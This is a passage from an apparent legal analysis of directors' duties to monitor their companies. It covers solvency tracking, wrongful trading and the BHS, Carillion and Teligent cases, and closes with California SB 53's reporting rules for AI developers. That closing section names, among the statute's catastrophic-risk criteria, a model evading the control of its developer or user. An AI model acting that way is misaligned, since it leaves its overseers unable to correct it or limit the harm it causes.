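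The minutes should record what the board decided about the warning, including any decision to leave the matter with managers. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that recording each risk's diagnosis, owner and response helped Boeing. Such records can also help plaintiffs. Clovis's shareholders built their case on the company's own slides, and a promise to report back in June looks bad if the June minutes do not mention it. Each open warning should therefore stay on the agenda until the board has seen evidence that the fix worked and recorded its decision to close the matter.

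## Tracking solvency when the company may fail

When a company may fail, its directors need financial information more often and in more detail, because the losses from their mistakes start to fall on different people. While the company can comfortably pay its debts, bad decisions cost the shareholders money. Once it cannot, further losses fall mainly on suppliers, lenders, employees and pensioners, who have no vote on who runs it. English law therefore requires directors of a failing company to consider its creditors' interests, and it can make them pay if they keep trading after any realistic hope of rescue has gone.

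### Two ways to be insolvent

A company is cash-flow insolvent if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, and balance-sheet insolvent if its debts exceed its assets. Many companies are insolvent on only one of these tests. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the leading case on directors and creditors, Lord Briggs gave the example of start-ups that owe more than they own until their product sells, and later make their shareholders rich. Lord Justice Snowden quoted him in the Court of Appeal in *Next Generation Holdings Limited & Anor v Alec Finch & Anor* (2026) and confirmed that directors have no general duty to stop an insolvent company from trading.

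For the cash-flow test, directors need a forecast of money coming in and going out, usually week by week for about the next three months. They should look for the lowest cash balance, since a retailer with plenty of cash in December can still miss the rent in September. Comparing earlier forecasts with actual cash flows shows how far to trust the next one. If the forecast depends on selling a building by a certain date, directors should ask who the buyer is and what happens if the sale slips by a month.

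Directors also need to know the loan terms. Many loans contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping profits above a set multiple of the interest bill, and a lender can demand early repayment if the company breaks one. Other lenders may then have the right to do the same. A board in difficulty should know when each covenant is next due for testing, how close the company is to breaking it, and which debts fall due over the coming year. Centro's directors knew which debts were falling due but did not compare them with the accounts.

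The balance-sheet test depends on realistic values. Stock may fetch a fraction of its cost in a closing-down sale, and a loan to the parent company is worth little if the parent cannot repay it.

### What directors ought to have concluded

Wrongful trading claims come under section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986. They arise when a company has gone into insolvent liquidation or insolvent administration, in which an outside specialist takes over to rescue or sell the business. A judge can order a director to contribute to the company's assets if, at some earlier point, the director "knew or ought to have concluded that there was no reasonable prospect" of avoiding that outcome. What a director ought to have concluded depends on the same two-part standard as section 174 of the Companies Act.

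Poor information does not protect directors. Alexander, Stonefrost and Willson, in *Magnum Opus on Wrongful Trading and Misfeasance*, list the principles that both sides accepted in the BHS case. Directors must obtain enough financial information to monitor the company's solvency, and a judge can consider information they could have found with reasonable diligence. The second principle comes from a 1989 case about a fruit importer whose accounts were long overdue. The judge treated its directors as knowing what the accounts would have shown if they had been ready on time.

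Under the other principles, directors may properly trade at a loss, and judges should be slow to push them into liquidating the company at the first sign of trouble. But directors need a rational basis for expecting the company to recover. Judges call trading on without one "Micawberism", after the Dickens character who always trusted that something would turn up.

Section 214(3) provides a defence for a director who, from the point when failure became unavoidable, took every step that he ought to have taken to minimise creditors' losses. The director has to prove this, which Alexander and colleagues describe as a high hurdle. Reducing the overall shortfall is not enough if doing so exposed particular creditors to new risk. A builder who pays last year's suppliers with materials bought on credit from new ones may leave the total shortfall unchanged, but the new suppliers are worse off than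 if he had stopped trading.

### Sequana and the earlier duty to creditors

*Sequana* concerned the period before failure becomes unavoidable. In May 2009 a subsidiary of Sequana, a French paper group, paid its parent a dividend of €135 million. The subsidiary was solvent on both tests but faced a pollution bill of uncertain size. It went into insolvent administration nearly ten years later. A company that had taken over the subsidiary's claims argued that the directors should have considered creditors' interests when they paid the dividend.

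The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because a real but distant risk of insolvency was not enough, but all five judges agreed that directors must at some point take creditors' interests into account. The duty begins when the company is insolvent, when insolvency is imminent, or when insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Directors must then weigh creditors' interests against shareholders', giving creditors' interests more weight as the company's position worsens. Once insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, creditors' interests are paramount.

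The judges did not settle whether a director must know of the insolvency for the duty to arise. Lord Briggs, with whom two others agreed, thought the duty began when directors knew or ought to have known of the company's condition, and Snowden's 2026 summary adopts his view. Mishcon de Reya's *Misfeasant Trading vs Wrongful Trading* (2024) says the court left the question open, while Gatehouse Chambers' *Directors Duties After The BHS Decisions* (2024) interprets Lord Reed as imposing no knowledge requirement.

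Whether the duty has a knowledge requirement would matter most to a director whom a dishonest finance chief had deceived with convincing accounts. On Briggs's version, that director owes creditors nothing extra until a reasonable person would have realised the accounts were false. Without a knowledge requirement, he could breach a duty he had no means of knowing he owed. The two versions usually give the same result for a director who never asked about the cash position, because he ought to have known.

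### BHS, sold for £1

British Home Stores made operating profits of about £100 million a year in the early 2000s but lost money every year from 2009 to 2014. Its cumulative operating loss had reached £442 million by the time it was sold, according to Chambers and Partners' *Wrongful trading*. In March 2015 Sir Philip Green's retail group sold it for £1 to Retail Acquisitions, a company fronted by Dominic Chappell. Gatehouse Chambers describe Chappell as a former racing driver who had been bankrupt three times and had no retail experience.

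Chappell joined the board with Lennart Henningson, a friend who was also a director of Retail Acquisitions. Dominic Chandler, the group's general counsel, became a director a few days later. The new owner could not provide much money. According to Burges Salmon's *BHS what the landmark judgments mean for the directors of distressed businesses*, management sold some properties and took out short-term, extremely expensive loans secured on others. The group went into administration on 25 April 2016, a month after its creditors had approved a rescue plan. About 11,000 people lost their jobs.

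The liquidators argued that the directors ought to have known almost from the start that insolvency was unavoidable. They offered the judge six possible dates between 17 April and 8 September 2015. Mr Justice Leech rejected the first five, because the directors could still reasonably rely on a turnaround plan. By 8 September they could not. Howard Kennedy's *Policing directors' conduct* (2024) lists what should by then have been clear:

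- BHS could meet its debts only by borrowing more.
- Insurers had withdrawn the cover that suppliers relied on when they sold to BHS on credit.
- The planned property sales would not bring in enough money soon enough.

A board could have tracked each of these monthly. On 8 September the directors instead approved another costly secured loan, the Grovepoint facility.

Leech found that the duty to consider creditors arose earlier, by late June 2015. By then BHS had failed to find lasting working capital, and the directors ought to have known that insolvent administration was more likely than not. On 26 June the company took out a loan known as ACE II, which put its remaining property at risk. Retail Acquisitions received a £2 million arrangement fee for the loan, and Henningson received a secret £300,000 commission. Gatehouse Chambers' *BHS directors liable for trading misfeasance* (2024) reports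 Leech's finding that obtaining these payments was an improper purpose for the loan. He also found that the board had not considered creditors at all, and that if it had, it would have put the group into administration immediately.

### Why professional advice did not save the directors

BHS had employed well-known law and accountancy firms throughout, and none had told the board that insolvency was inevitable. Leech accepted that directors who rely on reputable advisers will normally have done their duty. He added that the weight of advice depends on what the advisers knew and what the board asked them.

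Advisers could explain the law and describe how serious BHS's finances were, but only the directors could judge whether the company could survive. Leech therefore gave little weight to the fact that nobody had told the directors to stop.

Leech also found that Chandler had used advice badly. According to the High Court's *Wright v Chappell* (2024), Chandler instructed the law firm Olswang on both the ACE II and the Grovepoint loans, each time only after the directors had made their decision. Olswang's lawyers raised difficulties that the board should have debated, and Leech was not satisfied that the exercise was more than "box-ticking". Mills & Reeve note that he also considered some of the minutes generic or formulaic, with no sign that the board had discussed the risks.

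Wilberforce Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Re BHS Group Ltd* (2024) questions the value of very expensive advice if directors cannot rely on it in a crisis like this one. Two Wilberforce barristers represented Henningson. The objection is fair for directors who put the right question to a properly informed adviser and follow the answer, but BHS's board had not done that. Based on the case, Mishcon de Reya recommends that the engagement terms say the advice is for the directors personally and covers whether continued trading is justified, and that the adviser receive full financial information.

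### Calculating what continued trading cost

A company's net deficiency is the amount by which its debts exceed its assets. Judges start by measuring how much this deficiency grew between the date when the directors should have acted and the date of liquidation or administration. The figures in this example of a building contractor are invented.

| £ million | 1 March: failure became unavoidable | 1 November: liquidation |
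|---|---|---|
| Assets | 20 | 9 |
| Debts | 32 | 39 |
| Net deficiency | 12 | 30 |

The deficiency grew by £18 million. Suppose that £3 million of this came from August storms that wrecked a half-finished building. The company would have had no building site in August if the directors had stopped trading in March, but English judges usually also require the loss to result from what made the conduct wrongful. In *Re Brian D Pierson (Contractors)*, the judge excluded the effects of bad weather from a section 214 award. Here the directors' liability would therefore start at £15 million. Bad weather would be no excuse if the directors had left the site unprotected because the money had run out.

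A pension deficit changes with investment markets, whether or not the employer is trading well. At BHS it moved so much that it distorted the figures. In the table below, the June figure without the pension deficit is an estimate derived from the final award, and the other figures come from the judgment.

| Start date, 2015 | Increase in net deficiency by 25 April 2016 | Increase without the pension deficit | What the judge decided |
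|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | £70.1 million | £140.1 million | No liability for trading on |
| 26 June | £133.5 million | About £113.7 million | Breach of the duty to consider creditors |
| 8 September | £45.5 million | £76.5 million | Wrongful trading |

Excluding pensions, the increase is smaller for later start dates because BHS was steadily selling its assets and spending the cash, so it had less left to lose by September.

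### The wrongful trading awards

For wrongful trading, Leech began with the agreed £45.5 million and deducted £3.5 million that Keith Smith, another director and Chappell's uncle, had paid to settle. He held Chappell responsible for half of the remaining £42 million, Henningson and Chandler for 15% each, and Smith and the chief executive, Darren Topp, for 10% each. Henningson and Chandler each had to contribute £6.5 million, slightly more than 15%. Chappell, who had taken no part in the trial, was later ordered to pay £21.5 million.

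Leech thought Chandler was honest but out of his depth, and had some sympathy for him. Chandler had earned £253,819 from BHS and had net assets of £467,458, so £6.5 million could ruin him. Leech refused to reduce the sum. He reasoned that creditors would get nothing if directors could escape liability by showing that they had no insurance and no money. Chandler then settled every claim against him for £730,000, according to Debevoise's *Multi-Million Pound Personal Liability for Former BHS Directors for Wrongful Trading* (2024).

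### £110 million for trading misfeasance

The liquidators also sought to recover the same kind of loss under section 212 of the Insolvency Act, which lets them pursue a director or other officer of the company for misfeasance, meaning a breach of duty. They argued that the directors had breached the *Sequana* duty by trading on without considering creditors. Leech agreed and called this "trading misfeasance".

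In August 2024 Leech had to decide how much the breach had cost. Henningson's lawyers wanted to limit compensation to the loss from the ACE II loan itself. Leech held that the loan had enabled BHS to continue trading, so the starting point was the whole increase in the net deficiency (Melegari, 2024, *BHS directors ordered to pay over £100m*). The liquidators still had to prove that the breach was an effective cause of the loss and that the loss fell within the scope of the duty. Changes in the pension scheme's deficit fell outside that scope because markets had caused them.

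The judge reduced the £133.5 million to £110.23 million by deducting the pension element and the £3.5 million from Smith. Mishcon de Reya puts the pension element at £19 million, although the final award implies nearer £19.8 million. Henningson and Chappell are jointly and severally liable for the £110.23 million, so the liquidators can collect all of it from either man.

The treatment of pensions happened to favour the directors both times. Leaving them out reduced the June figure by nearly £20 million. If the parties had also left them out of the September figure, it would have been £31 million higher.

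### Does the BHS ruling bypass section 214?

Henningson owed £6.5 million under section 214 for trading on when failure was inevitable, and a joint £110 million in misfeasance for trading on when it was only probable. A judge can divide responsibility between directors under section 214, but Leech declined to do so on the misfeasance claim. Liquidators will usually prefer a misfeasance claim because it starts earlier, has a lower threshold and can bring in more money. Before the August ruling, Wilberforce Chambers objected that such an award would let liquidators "shoe-horn" wrongful trading into misfeasance and avoid Parliament's strict test of knowledge. Hailsham Chambers similarly thought that the claim "seems to cut around" that test.

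Wilberforce Chambers also found it confusing that dutiful directors would have closed BHS in June, when the judge accepted that it might still have survived. Leech's answer was that BHS could continue only by risking its last property on very expensive borrowing, and creditors carried the whole risk if this failed. In *Sequana*, Lord Hodge had said that the lack of any remedy for extreme conduct before section 214 applies might be a gap in the law. According to JD Supra, Leech also thought that the scope of the directors' duties provided an "adequate control mechanism".

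The strongest point in the ruling's favour is that directors who have done their job can defend themselves quite easily. If the BHS board had considered creditors in good faith and decided that continuing to trade was best for them, the misfeasance claim would have failed even if the decision was wrong. Gatehouse Chambers add the condition that an intelligent person in the directors' position could have held the same view. Section 214 has no such defence, because good intentions are not enough once failure is inevitable. The heavier award therefore punished the directors for never considering creditors, which is easier to justify than punishing them for misjudging BHS's chances.

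The size of the award against Henningson is harder to defend. Leech accepted that, for several individual payments, Henningson's protests would have changed nothing because Chappell would have had him removed. But Leech also found that the companies would have gone into administration in June if Henningson and Chandler had done their duty. Howard Kennedy reports that some lawyers regard BHS as a hard case that made bad law, although the firm sees the ruling as a sensible development of *Sequana*.

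### Later rulings

*Next Generation* gives future defendants some help, though it does not mention BHS. The Finches, a father and son who ran an insurance broker, had secretly used its clients' money to cover its losses. The trial judge held them liable for £7.1 million of trading losses, reasoning that the broker would have closed if they had acted properly. On appeal, Snowden replaced this with £3.67 million, which covered the missing client money and the cost of investigating it. The Finches' fraud had given the broker the opportunity to go on losing money, but the losses came from its ordinary business.

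Snowden noted that nobody had found that the Finches failed to consider creditors in the way *Sequana* requires. He also thought it easy to attribute a growing deficiency to continued trading in a typical section 214 case. BHS falls between those two situations. Its directors did breach the *Sequana* duty, and the loan kept the shops trading. But a defendant in a similar case could now argue that many of the later losses came from selling clothes and furniture unprofitably, and that the loan only provided the opportunity for them.

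In December 2025 Mr Justice Fancourt considered the creditor duty in a dispute over the delivery company Yodel. According to Mondaq's *Yodel v Corlett*, he confirmed that balance-sheet insolvency can trigger the duty by itself, but on a "sliding scale", so directors of a well-funded company that trades successfully and pays its bills have a lighter duty than directors of a company that is running out of cash. His main finding was that the share warrants were falsified, and he discussed the creditor duty only in case that finding was wrong, so other judges need not follow his view of the duty.

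The Supreme Court has also narrowed what counts as good faith. In *Saxon Woods v Costa* (2026), a company chairman misled the board to delay a sale because he believed the delay would serve the company best. The court held that good faith requires honest conduct as well as honest belief, according to Mondaq's *Saxon Woods Investments Limited v Costa [2026] UKSC 21*. A director who sincerely thought trading on would help creditors, but hid the cash forecast from his colleagues, could therefore lose the defence that BHS's board might have had.

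### Insolvent trading in Australia and New Zealand

| Rule | When directors are at risk | What they may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| England, section 214 | Insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable | Up to the increase in the net deficiency, as the judge thinks proper |
| England, duty to consider creditors | The company is insolvent, or insolvency is imminent or probable | The loss caused by the breach |
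| Australia, section 588G | The company takes on a debt when there are reasonable grounds to suspect insolvency | Creditors' losses on those debts |
| New Zealand, sections 135 and 136 | The business creates a substantial risk of serious loss to creditors, or takes on an obligation without reasonable grounds to believe it can meet it | The worsening of creditors' position, or the new debts |

Australia uses only the cash-flow test, but its law on insolvent trading is strict. Directors must stop the company from taking on a debt if the company is insolvent or the debt would make it insolvent, and a reasonable person in their position would be aware of grounds to suspect this. Until 2017, Australian directors had much less freedom than English directors, who may keep trading an insolvent company while they reasonably hope to save it. The Australian Parliament then created a safe harbour to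 stop boards from calling in administrators too early.

Under section 588GA of the Corporations Act, a director who starts to suspect insolvency gains protection by developing a plan that is reasonably likely to lead to a better outcome for the company than immediate administration or liquidation. The protection covers debts connected with the plan. To decide whether a plan meets the test, a judge may consider whether the director:

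- is "properly informing himself or herself of the company's financial position";
- is taking steps to prevent misconduct that could affect the company's ability to pay its debts;
- is making sure that the company keeps appropriate financial records;
- has obtained advice from a suitably qualified adviser and given that adviser enough information;
- is developing or carrying out a restructuring plan.

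A director loses the protection if the company seriously or repeatedly fails to pay employees' entitlements or file tax returns on time. The protection covers only civil liability for insolvent trading, so ASIC could still sue a director for carelessness under section 180. BHS's directors would have struggled to use it because, although they had a turnaround plan, there was hardly any record that the board had compared the plan's risks with those of immediate administration.

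New Zealand's leading case concerns Mainzeal, a large construction company that collapsed in February 2013 owing unsecured creditors about NZ$110 million. It had lent heavily to companies in its owners' group, which did not repay it, and its debts had exceeded its other assets for years. Mainzeal stayed in business partly by using money that it owed to subcontractors. The directors, including Dame Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister, relied on the group's assurances of support, which were not legally binding.

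In 2023 New Zealand's Supreme Court held four directors of Mainzeal liable. They had traded recklessly under section 135 of the Companies Act 1993, but the liquidators had not shown that creditors as a whole ended up worse off. On an English net-deficiency calculation, the directors might have paid nothing. The court instead compensated creditors for obligations that Mainzeal had taken on without reasonable grounds to expect it could meet them, in breach of section 136. Continued trading had moved much of the loss from older creditors to newer ones, which a comparison of total debts and assets does not show.

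The court awarded NZ$39.8 million plus interest. It held Richard Yan, who controlled the group, liable for all of it and capped the other three directors' liability at NZ$6.6 million each. The judges accepted that directors who discover their company is in trouble may take a reasonable time to get advice and decide what to do, but Mainzeal's directors had known about the unpaid loans for years.

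## Proving that directors failed to inform themselves

The liquidators who sued the directors of BHS and Mainzeal had the companies' own files, but a shareholder who suspects that a board never learned of a danger starts with little more than news reports. She has to obtain documents that show what reached the directors, persuade a judge to let the claim proceed, prove that better information would have changed the outcome, and put a figure on the loss. Directors usually win long before the question of loss arises.

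### Access to the board's records

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Shareholders depend on it because they normally cannot demand documents through a lawsuit until a judge has refused to dismiss the case.

The statute used not to define "books and records", and shareholders often fought companies for informal emails, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). On 25 March 2025 the legislature restricted the term to formal documents. For claims about oversight, the ones that matter most on the list from Perkins Coie, a law firm, are:

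- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of what they decided;
- materials that the board or its committees received "in connection with actions taken";
- communications to shareholders generally over the past three years.

The list also includes the questionnaires that directors fill in about their independence. The old rules still apply to shareholder requests made on or before 17 February 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025).

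A judge can order a company to hand over more records if it lacks basic ones such as board minutes, as Goodwin (2025) explains. A judge can also do so if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the extra records are essential. According to Mondaq, this second route might give shareholders access to emails, though it would be difficult. Companies may also insist that everything they hand over counts as part of any later complaint. If a shareholder quotes an alarming line out of context, the judge can then read the rest of the records.

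The wording about "actions taken" could cause trouble because oversight claims are usually about boards that took no action. A company might argue that a safety report its directors merely noted is not on the list, and a shareholder would reply that noting a report is itself an action.

### Why the board usually keeps control of the claim

Because the claim belongs to the company, a Delaware shareholder must either ask the board to sue or show, with specific facts, that at least half the current directors could not fairly consider the request. A director cannot consider it fairly if he gained personally from the wrongdoing, would probably be liable for it, or is too close to someone in either position.

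Exculpation clauses make this much harder. Because directors owe no damages for carelessness, having been careless does not stop them from considering the claim fairly. Before she can question anyone, the shareholder must therefore use formal records to show that each director knowingly neglected his duties. If half the board has been replaced since the events, she may fail even with good evidence, because the new directors would not be liable.

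British shareholders who sue directors must first produce evidence of an apparent case to get the court's permission to continue. ClientEarth, an environmental group that held shares in Shell, tried to sue Shell's directors over their handling of climate risk. It argued that their general duties implied six more specific ones. The judge refused permission, first on the written documents and again after a hearing. According to HSF Kramer (2024), he found the specific duties misconceived because they would have dictated how directors should manage the business.

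### Teligent and the missing slide

A bankrupt company's representative avoids most of these obstacles. Teligent, a New Jersey drug maker, needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for everything it sold. It went bankrupt in October 2021 after five years of critical inspections. Alfred Giuliano, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to administer what remained, took over a shareholder's lawsuit against the former directors and officers. Because the company was now suing in its own right, he did not have to show that the old board was unfit to decide whether to sue, and he also had the managers' emails.

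In September 2016, just after inspectors had listed five problems at Teligent's main laboratory, the chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, asked whether the slides for the coming board meeting should mention the inspection. Stephen Richardson, the chief scientific officer, thought they should not, because "formal slides tend to indicate we know exactly where we are going". Neither the slides nor the minutes mention it. The first recorded discussion came in November 2017, when Grenfell-Gardner told the board about a later inspection and said he did not expect it to affect approvals. In 2019, shortly before another inspection, he and a plant manager discussed walling off part of a facility, and the manager wrote that they did not have "enough lipstick for that pig".

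In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2025) explained that no board committee was responsible for FDA compliance and that managers had no instructions to report on it. The audit committee's minutes for 30 meetings never mention the subject. She called this "about as close to an utter failure as it gets" and allowed the plaintiff to proceed with the claim that the directors had set up no reporting system.

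She dismissed the claim that the same directors had ignored red flags. Managers had chosen what to tell the board and how to describe it, so the directors probably did not understand how serious the FDA's letters were. The better a plaintiff proves that nothing reached the board, the harder it is to prove that the board ignored a warning. Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson could not claim the same lack of understanding, and she allowed a red-flag claim against both as officers.

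Giuliano could read the managers' emails but not the directors' own communications, so he was little better placed than a shareholder to show what the directors knew. The case against the directors rested mostly on missing committees and gaps in the minutes. Shareholders can still get evidence of both under the narrower section 220, but they would not normally see the exchange about the slide. The 2025 amendment may therefore protect managers who withhold information more than it protects boards that never ask for it.

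In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2026) refused in August to let the defendants seek judgment without a trial, except on their argument that Giuliano had sued too late on some claims. The defendants say Teligent's own documents prove it had a reporting system, but McCormick thought that question needed witnesses.

### Would a better-informed board have changed anything?

At trial a plaintiff must prove that the information would have reached the board by a certain date, that the directors would have acted on it, and that their action would have prevented the harm. Boeing's shareholders had trouble showing this for the first crash. In the Teligent case, Giuliano alleged that the finance chief, Damian Finio, had not told the board how much the company was paying a consultant to fix its compliance problems. McCormick dismissed the claim at the outset because Giuliano had not explained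 what harm this caused.

The remaining Teligent defendants can make a similar argument. The company hired one consultant after the 2016 inspection and another in 2017, but the violations still got worse each year. Giuliano will probably have to show what the directors would have done that the managers did not, such as replacing Grenfell-Gardner or halting production until the laboratory met the rules. He can then claim only the losses those steps would have avoided.

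Losses are easiest to measure when a regulator has set the figure. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking a 2012 agreement about users' privacy. The fine followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data while working for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Shareholders of Meta, Facebook's parent company, sued Mark Zuckerberg and other directors, alleging that the board had repeatedly failed to stop the violations and had agreed to the fine partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They wanted the directors to repay $8 billion for the fine and legal costs, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*.

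Oversight claims hardly ever reach trial. This one did in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second morning of a planned eight-day hearing. They kept the sum secret until November, when a court filing showed it was $190 million, under 4% of the fine. Insurers are paying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The money goes to Meta, not to the investors who sued, as Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) notes. The board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. The court approved the deal in April 2026 without ruling on whether the directors had done their job.

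### What Carillion's accounts concealed

Britain's best chance of a ruling on uninformed directors, the Carillion case, also ended without one. Carillion's accounts depended on estimates of how its building contracts would turn out. Under the accounting standard then in force, a builder halfway through a profitable contract recorded half the expected profit, but a builder who expected a loss had to record all of it at once. In a hypothetical example, a hospital will cost £110 million to build, the agreed price is £100 million, and the builder hopes to charge the client another £20 million for disputed changes. If the builder counts that £20 million, it expects a £10 million profit and records £5 million of it at the halfway point. If it does not, it must record a £10 million loss immediately, a difference of £15 million.

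Carillion's managers made such judgments under pressure to meet targets set by chief executive Richard Howson and other senior executives. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2026) to Howson compares the official forecasts for four large projects with what the people running those projects expected.

| Project | Official forecast (£ million) | Internal assessment (£ million) | Gap by April 2017 (£ million) |
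|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Liverpool hospital | 13.6 profit | 21 loss | 72 |
| Battersea Power Station | About 10 profit | 25 loss | Over 43 |
| Midland Metropolitan hospital | 17.7 profit | 15.7 loss | Over 33 |
| Aberdeen bypass | 10 loss | 78 loss | Over 85 |

The forecasts and assessments are from December 2016, except those for the Midland hospital, which are from April 2017. The gaps in the last column add up to about £233 million. In July 2017 Carillion set aside £240 million for the same four projects, as part of the £845 million write-off that cut its share price by 70% in three days.

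Howson knew of these gaps, and in October 2016 he received a summary that marked 11 of 16 major projects red and put the likely shortfall on disputed sums at £173 million. The board and its audit committee did not see that summary. Their own reports showed between £42 million and £44 million of revenue that clients had not yet agreed, and no material deterioration in the big projects. The review meetings Howson chaired left no proper record of the accounting judgments for anyone to check later.

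The Insolvency Service's *Former director of Carillion banned for 11 years* reports that Carillion's 2016 accounts overstated its result by at least £208.5 million, showing a profit of £146.7 million when the company had lost at least £61.7 million. Carillion still paid a £54.4 million dividend in June 2017, a month before the write-off.

### How the cases against the executives ended

The FCA decided in 2022 to fine Howson £397,800. He challenged the decision before a tribunal but withdrew in February 2026. He paid less because the FCA accepted a lower figure for his income and gave him a discount for co-operating. The two finance directors, Richard Adam and Zafar Khan, also dropped their challenges. The notice to Howson therefore states that its findings are the FCA's own and that no judge has ruled on them.

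In January 2021 the Insolvency Service, which investigates failed companies for the government, started disqualification proceedings against eight former Carillion directors. The three executives settled in 2023 by giving undertakings, which are binding promises not to run a company, and none admitted fraud. Adam's undertaking lasts twelve and a half years, Khan's eleven and Howson's eight, according to Macfarlanes' *Carillion disqualification proceedings dropped*.

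### The case against the non-executives

The five non-executives refused to settle. The Insolvency Service argued that they had a duty to know the company's true financial position at all times, and were unfit to be directors because they had not known it. Johnson (2023) reports in *'Twas the night before trial* that the service's barrister called this a test case.

In 2022 the non-executives asked the High Court to make the government explain its allegations. According to Erskine Chambers' *Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy v Adam*, the government alleged, among other things, that the directors had approved steps they "ought to have known" were inappropriate. But it also said it was not alleging any breach of duty. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith asked, "What standard of conduct is being applied?" She ordered the government to set out the conduct it relied on and the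 standard by which the court should judge that conduct.

The government dropped the case on Friday 13 October 2023, when the trial was due to open the following Monday. The Insolvency Service told Tansley (2023) only that continuing was "no longer in the public interest". The directors' solicitors, Herbert Smith Freehills, said in *Directors' Liability* (2023) that the service had never alleged negligence and had relied on a form of strict liability that English law does not recognise.

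The solicitors had an interest in that account, but it fits both the judge's complaint and the evidence. To prove negligence, the Insolvency Service would have had to point to a figure or remark that a careful non-executive would have questioned, and the executives had kept the worst figures out of the board's papers. ASIC ran into the same difficulty with Star's board. But a negligence case could have started with a parliamentary inquiry's finding that one non-executive, Keith Cochrane, knew shareholders were worried about Carillion's debt and pension deficit but showed little sign of pressing the point.

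### Can a director be at fault for not knowing?

No judge has ruled on the duty that the Insolvency Service proposed, but earlier cases suggest how far directors would have to go to inform themselves. In *Singer v Beckett*, a liquidator sued directors who had relied on their finance director's figures. The directors had examined and questioned the figures to a suitable extent, and the judge dismissed the claim, saying that "the duty is not to ensure that the company gets everything right".

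In a 2021 case, a company that was supposed to sell water-purification products became part of a VAT fraud. Judge Prentis found its non-executive director "blind as to what was actually happening". According to Mishcon de Reya's *The Court disqualifies experienced non-executive director* (2022), the director knew that the executives had criminal records but made few checks. When turnover jumped, he accepted that product trials explained it, although trials cost money and do not bring in sales. He did not know about the fraud, but the accounts he had been reading gave him reason to doubt what he was told. The judge disqualified him for four years.

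Disqualification cases also avoid one of the hardest stages of a lawsuit, proving causation. In March 2026 Lex Greensill, founder of the collapsed finance firm Greensill Capital, argued that the government had to prove his conduct had helped to cause the insolvency. Mr Justice Trower rejected this, according to Wedlake Bell. The government must still prove that a director is unfit, which generally means showing very serious incompetence if there was no dishonesty.

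### Hindsight and the minutes

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone who reads Carillion's 2016 board papers today knows about the £845 million, so the flat line of unagreed revenue looks suspicious, though in 2016 it may have looked like stability. The best protection against this bias is to pick a date and list what each director had seen by then, as Mr Justice Leech did with the six dates in the BHS case.

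A judge who considers only what the board received will tend to excuse directors who received little information because they asked for little. The reasonable-care tests in England and Australia correct for this bias, but Delaware's bad faith test mostly does not.

Minutes are the main evidence of whether directors informed themselves, but they are a poor record of what people said. They are usually summaries written afterwards, so a subject missing from them may have been discussed but not recorded. Teligent's directors argued that this had happened with the 2016 inspection, because managers' emails suggested that the board had heard about it. McCormick could not accept this at such an early stage of the case. Even if it was true, she said, it would show only that managers told the board things when they chose to.

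Under the amended section 220, a company with complete minutes can usually keep its emails private, while one without them risks having to produce other records. This gives companies a good reason to take minutes but a weaker one to include anything awkward in them, and a manager who shares Richardson's view of formal slides may prefer to brief directors by telephone.

### Do oversight claims reach too far?

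Critics think these lawsuits punish directors for their managers' failures. Baker Botts' *Delaware's Teligent Decision* argues that the oversight rule is leading some companies to consider incorporating in Texas or Nevada instead. In Britain, the Carillion non-executives' solicitors said that nobody would want to be a non-executive director if the Insolvency Service's test became law. Their clients faced almost six years of investigation and litigation over a theory that the government then abandoned, and a director without insurance could have gone bankrupt defending himself.

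The complaint about cost is stronger than the one about the law. Teligent is an odd example of overreach, because its board had no system for keeping track of the regulator that decided whether the company could sell its products. Delaware judges dismiss most claims against boards that had such a system.

Defenders of the rule reply that it has its main effect before any lawsuit, when a company's lawyers tell the board what the last defendants did wrong. This is hard to measure, because a disaster that a board prevents leaves no court record, and some of the effect is surely just paperwork. But lawyers can draw good advice even from cases that the defendants won. After the Carillion case collapsed, HSF Kramer, which represented the non-executives, advised directors to check whether all their information was reaching them through a few narrow channels.

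## What AI developers must already report to their boards

Teligent's regulator had inspected drug makers for decades, whereas the companies that build the most capable AI models have had specific safety rules for little more than a year. These rules concern catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI system contributes to mass death or very large damage. Most require a company to inform a government agency or the public, and few require anyone to inform the company's directors. A regulator could therefore learn of a serious incident before the board does.

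### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have heavier duties.

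The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
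- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. Shareholders who sue directors on a company's behalf have to show what the company lost, whereas SB 53 is about harm to everyone else.

Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they respond to the results. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. Another is "internal governance practices", but the Act lets the developer decide what these are, so a framework could comply without mentioning the board.

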